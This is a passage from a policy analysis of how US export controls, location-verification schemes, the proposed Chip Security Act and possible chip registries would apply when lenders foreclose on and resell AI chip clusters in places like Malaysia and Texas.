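The rule could also affect who buys the chips. Suppose a lender is selling $50 million of chips in Malaysia that lose 3 per cent of their value each month. If a local buyer had to wait three months for a licence, the chips would lose about $4.4 million in value. An American buyer wouldn't need a licence, so a lender in a hurry might accept up to $4.4 million less from it. In these five countries, the rule therefore pushes sales towards the hyperscalers, even if they can't borrow more cheaply than other buyers.

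### A lender forecloses on a cluster in Malaysia

To see how the rules work together, suppose a Singaporean neocloud has 2,000 H100s at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. It imported them in 2025, when sending them there did not require an American licence. In 2027 it stops repaying its loan, and the lender takes over the cluster and looks for a buyer.

The lender might not need American permission to take ownership. Export law treats a change of end user or end use within a foreign country as a transfer. If the neocloud's staff kept running the machines for the same customers, the lender could argue that neither had changed. If the lender brought in a different company to run the site, that company would probably count as a new end user, and the transfer would need a licence unless the company was American.

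The sale is clearer because the buyer would normally become the new end user. The next table compares the American export approvals for this cluster with those for an identical one in Texas, assuming the buyer has no D:5 customers above the 12-million threshold.

| Buyer | Cluster in Malaysia | Cluster in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| American hyperscaler that keeps the chips on site | No licence, but someone must report the transfer | None |
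| Malaysian company that keeps the chips on site | Licence | None |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company that keeps the chips on site | Licence | Apparently none |
| Forty small firms near the site, each buying 50 chips | Licence for each non-American firm | None |
| Broker that sends the chips to China | Licence | Licence |

The Malaysian company needs a licence because of where the chips are, but the Chinese subsidiary would need one in any foreign country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023 the bureau has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company is located elsewhere.

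The forty small firms would not avoid the licence by buying small lots. The licence for the five countries depends on the type of chip and its location, while the 12-million threshold applies to the data-centre control. The law therefore covers small buyers in Malaysia, but the lender would have to arrange a licence for each buyer that wasn't American, which could mean forty licences. It might sell the whole cluster to one company to avoid the trouble, or it might not know that American law applied to a sale between two companies in Malaysia.

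A buyer that took over the cluster's existing customer contracts could also inherit a licensing violation. The cluster's 2,000 H100s have about 32 million units of TPP, so if a Chinese company rented half of them, its share would be above the threshold and the neocloud would have needed a licence by February 2027. If the neocloud did not get one, the lender might have to cancel the contract before the sale, which would make the cluster less valuable.

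The lender would also need to enforce its claim under Malaysian law, and Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from the country needs a permit. Malaysian officials would not learn from either requirement what the buyer will do with chips that stay in Johor.

American officials can fine a foreign lender or restrict its access to American goods, but they first have to learn about the sale. A large bank with business in New York would probably ask its lawyers before selling, but a small fund might not, and officials would not be notified automatically that 2,000 chips had a new owner. A real case may come soon, since Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary is losing a site with enough power for thousands of chips.

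### The same foreclosure in Texas

If the cluster were in Texas, a lender could usually seize and sell it under state commercial law without going to court, as long as the seizure was peaceful and the sale was commercially reasonable. If the neocloud filed for bankruptcy first, a judge would normally have to approve the sale. The judge would consider whether creditors were getting a fair deal but would have no duty to ask who would use the chips or for what.

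Other approvals depend on the size of the deal and the buyer's nationality. A hyperscaler buying a very large cluster might have to notify the antitrust authorities. If a foreign investor bought the neocloud as a going business, the government's foreign-investment committee could review the purchase and demand conditions like those in the Global Crossing agreement. The committee would have a much weaker basis for reviewing the sale of servers alone, and no basis if the buyer was American.

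An American buyer could then rent the cluster to customers in China. The data-centre control covers chips exported or transferred abroad, not chips that a Texas data centre bought in the United States. Unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act or something similar, the same 2,000 H100s could apparently serve a Chinese developer without a licence if they were in Texas, but not if they were in Johor.

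This gap matters for the pessimistic view because many American neoclouds keep their chips in the United States. If a broker bought fifty chips in Texas and illegally shipped them to Shanghai, the purchase would leave no government record to help investigators trace them. The problem for the optimistic view is that American law gives a Texas lender no reason to prefer a well-known buyer, so any consolidation there would depend on price.

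### How location verification works

Location verification tests whether a chip is where licences and sales records show it should be. The most promising method, called ping-based location verification in Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, times a signal from the chip to a trusted server and back.

The location check works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply five milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. The chip could be in a data centre in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

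The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't speed up the reply to make the chip seem closer. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key. Otherwise, a cheap computer in Johor could answer for a chip in Shanghai. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

A timely reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow or missing reply is only a reason to investigate. The chip might be in China, or it might have a bad connection. After a bust, many chips would sit unpowered in warehouses. If a fifth of 240,000 scattered chips were waiting there for buyers, 48,000 would fail to reply for legitimate reasons, and smuggled chips would be hard to pick out among them.

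Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen assessed whether the alternatives were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable in CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*. Physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, estimates based on a chip's network connections, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video did not meet the security criterion, and some had other weaknesses too.

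They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions to compare the two methods that passed. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. An inspector has to visit each site repeatedly, whereas a server can check thousands of chips automatically once the system is running. The comparison does not show how much smuggling either method would stop.

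CSET judges the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The main benefits would be leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. Feldgoise told Tavenner that these costs would deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much. CSET also warns that the technology has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends a trial period in which companies could choose their own method, followed by ping-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

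CSET's most useful recommendation for a bust is to make one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That organisation could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. The system would then not depend on a bankrupt neocloud to report its own sales. The new owner would still have to report legitimate moves, or a legally sold chip would look like a stolen one.

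Engineers could add ping-based checks to many chips already in use, because the checks can run through software and recent data-centre chips can already prove their identity with a built-in key. In December 2025, Nvidia said it was developing optional software that customers could install to monitor their chips, including their location. But a broker who plans to send chips to Shanghai will not install such software voluntarily, and chips without a suitable key would need inspections. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by requiring the seller to install the checks before completing a sale, while an identifiable company still controls the machines.

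### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of location verification for chips abroad. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

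The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as is practicable with current techniques, on whether the chip had been moved illegally to a forbidden destination. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as regular inspection. Chips already installed could therefore comply without new hardware. The duty applies to transfers within a foreign country, so it would also cover a lender's sale of the Johor cluster, but not a sale in Texas.

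The deadlines are long, and the committee's version roughly doubled several of them.

| Step | Version of May 2025 | Version of March 2026 | Latest date if the bill became law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a basic security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Require reports of possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Finish an assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
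| Require stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

A bust in 2027 could be over before the first deadline, and it would slow the replacement of old chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold during 2028 will provide about 60 per cent of the world's compute at the end of that year. If a bust cut 2028 sales to half the 2027 level, that year's chips would provide only about 23 per cent, and the rest would predate the requirement. Checks on new exports would then not cover most of the world's chips, so coverage abroad would depend on applying the requirement to old chips when they were resold.

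The reporting duty could also produce a lot of paperwork after a bust. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, and the company could not fix the problem within a reasonable time, it would have to tell the bureau. On a plain reading, this would include chips that sent no signal because they were unplugged. The bureau could handle this by letting owners register chips as in storage and inspecting a sample of them.

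Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also objects that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" and does not require them to be random. Owners who know the date can move or disguise equipment beforehand. The objection is a good one, because smugglers have already done this by copying serial numbers onto other machines. The Commerce Department could still choose to inspect at random, though.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in MIT Technology Review in which Foster recalled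 their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to reporters' questions about it, so the evidence is one supporter's memory of a conversation. The two statements can also both be true, because Nvidia's engineers might know how to make a chip respond to a signal even though nobody has yet tried to monitor millions of chips whose owners want to cheat. CSET's findings are closer to Foster's account on basic feasibility and to the association's on the remaining problems.

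Congress may pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which it almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Newsroom America reported on 13 November that the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On 18 November, negotiations were continuing, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

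### What a registry would add

Section 6(c) of the Chip Security Act could be a starting point for a registry. It would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and end user of every advanced chip that leaves the United States. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory because it would help with enforcement and could later help countries verify a treaty. Even a compulsory record would leave out chips that stay in the United States.

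A domestic registry would fill the largest gap in current law, but its accuracy would depend heavily on who had to report. In the earlier example of 100,000 scattered chips, sellers reported 95 per cent of sales, and a registry that relied on their reports lost track of about 195 of the 2,000 lots. If buyers also had to report, and did so at the same rate independently of sellers, a sale would go unrecorded only when both failed to report it. The registry would then lose track of about 10 lots, or 500 chips.

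A smuggler and a dishonest broker would agree not to report their sale. To give buyers a reason to report, a law could make ownership uncertain until the registry had recorded the sale. A company that bought unregistered chips might then be unable to borrow against them or prove that it owned them. Land registries in many countries work similarly. Uncertain ownership might not matter to a buyer who intended to use the chips secretly and never resell them.

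Lenders could help start the registry. In the United States, a lender with a claim on a borrower's equipment normally files a public notice with a state office to alert other lenders. The notice names the borrower and the lender but may describe the equipment only in general terms. If lenders also had to record the serial numbers and locations of chips used as collateral, officials would have a list of much of the hardware most likely to change hands in a credit-led bust. A separate rule would have to cover chips bought with cash.

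### What conditions of sale would add

Congress could require a lender or bankruptcy trustee to identify the buyer's real owners before selling a cluster above some size, and to keep location checks switched on during the transfer. Such conditions can stop a bad sale, whereas a registry records a sale after the parties have agreed to it. This would apply Egan and Heim's customer checks to a purchase instead of a rental.

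The government already attaches similar conditions to some exports. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China requires the final recipient, as a condition of getting the chips, to check its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. The rule also limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the quantity the seller ships to American customers.

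According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule required some approved data-centre operators to give the bureau 60 days' notice before transferring chips between countries. The government never enforced the rule and has now formally rescinded it. A similar requirement after a bust would give officials time to investigate a buyer. At 3 per cent a month, the wait would also cost a lender about 6 per cent of the chips' value, so Congress might want a shorter period for buyers that officials already know.

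Private contracts are a weaker way to impose such conditions than a statute, which could give every later owner the same duty. Nvidia or a lender could make the first buyer promise not to sell to strangers. But if that buyer broke the promise, the next owner would usually have no duty to Nvidia or the lender, because a contract binds only those who agree to it.

The size limit would also need care. If conditions applied only to sales above 760 H100-equivalents, a liquidator could avoid them by selling 700 chips at a time, but a limit of fifty would catch many harmless sales to universities and small companies. A registry would allow a better test based on each buyer's total holdings. If a company bought fifty chips from each of twenty sellers, the registry would show that it owned 1,000, and the conditions could apply to the purchase that took it over the limit.
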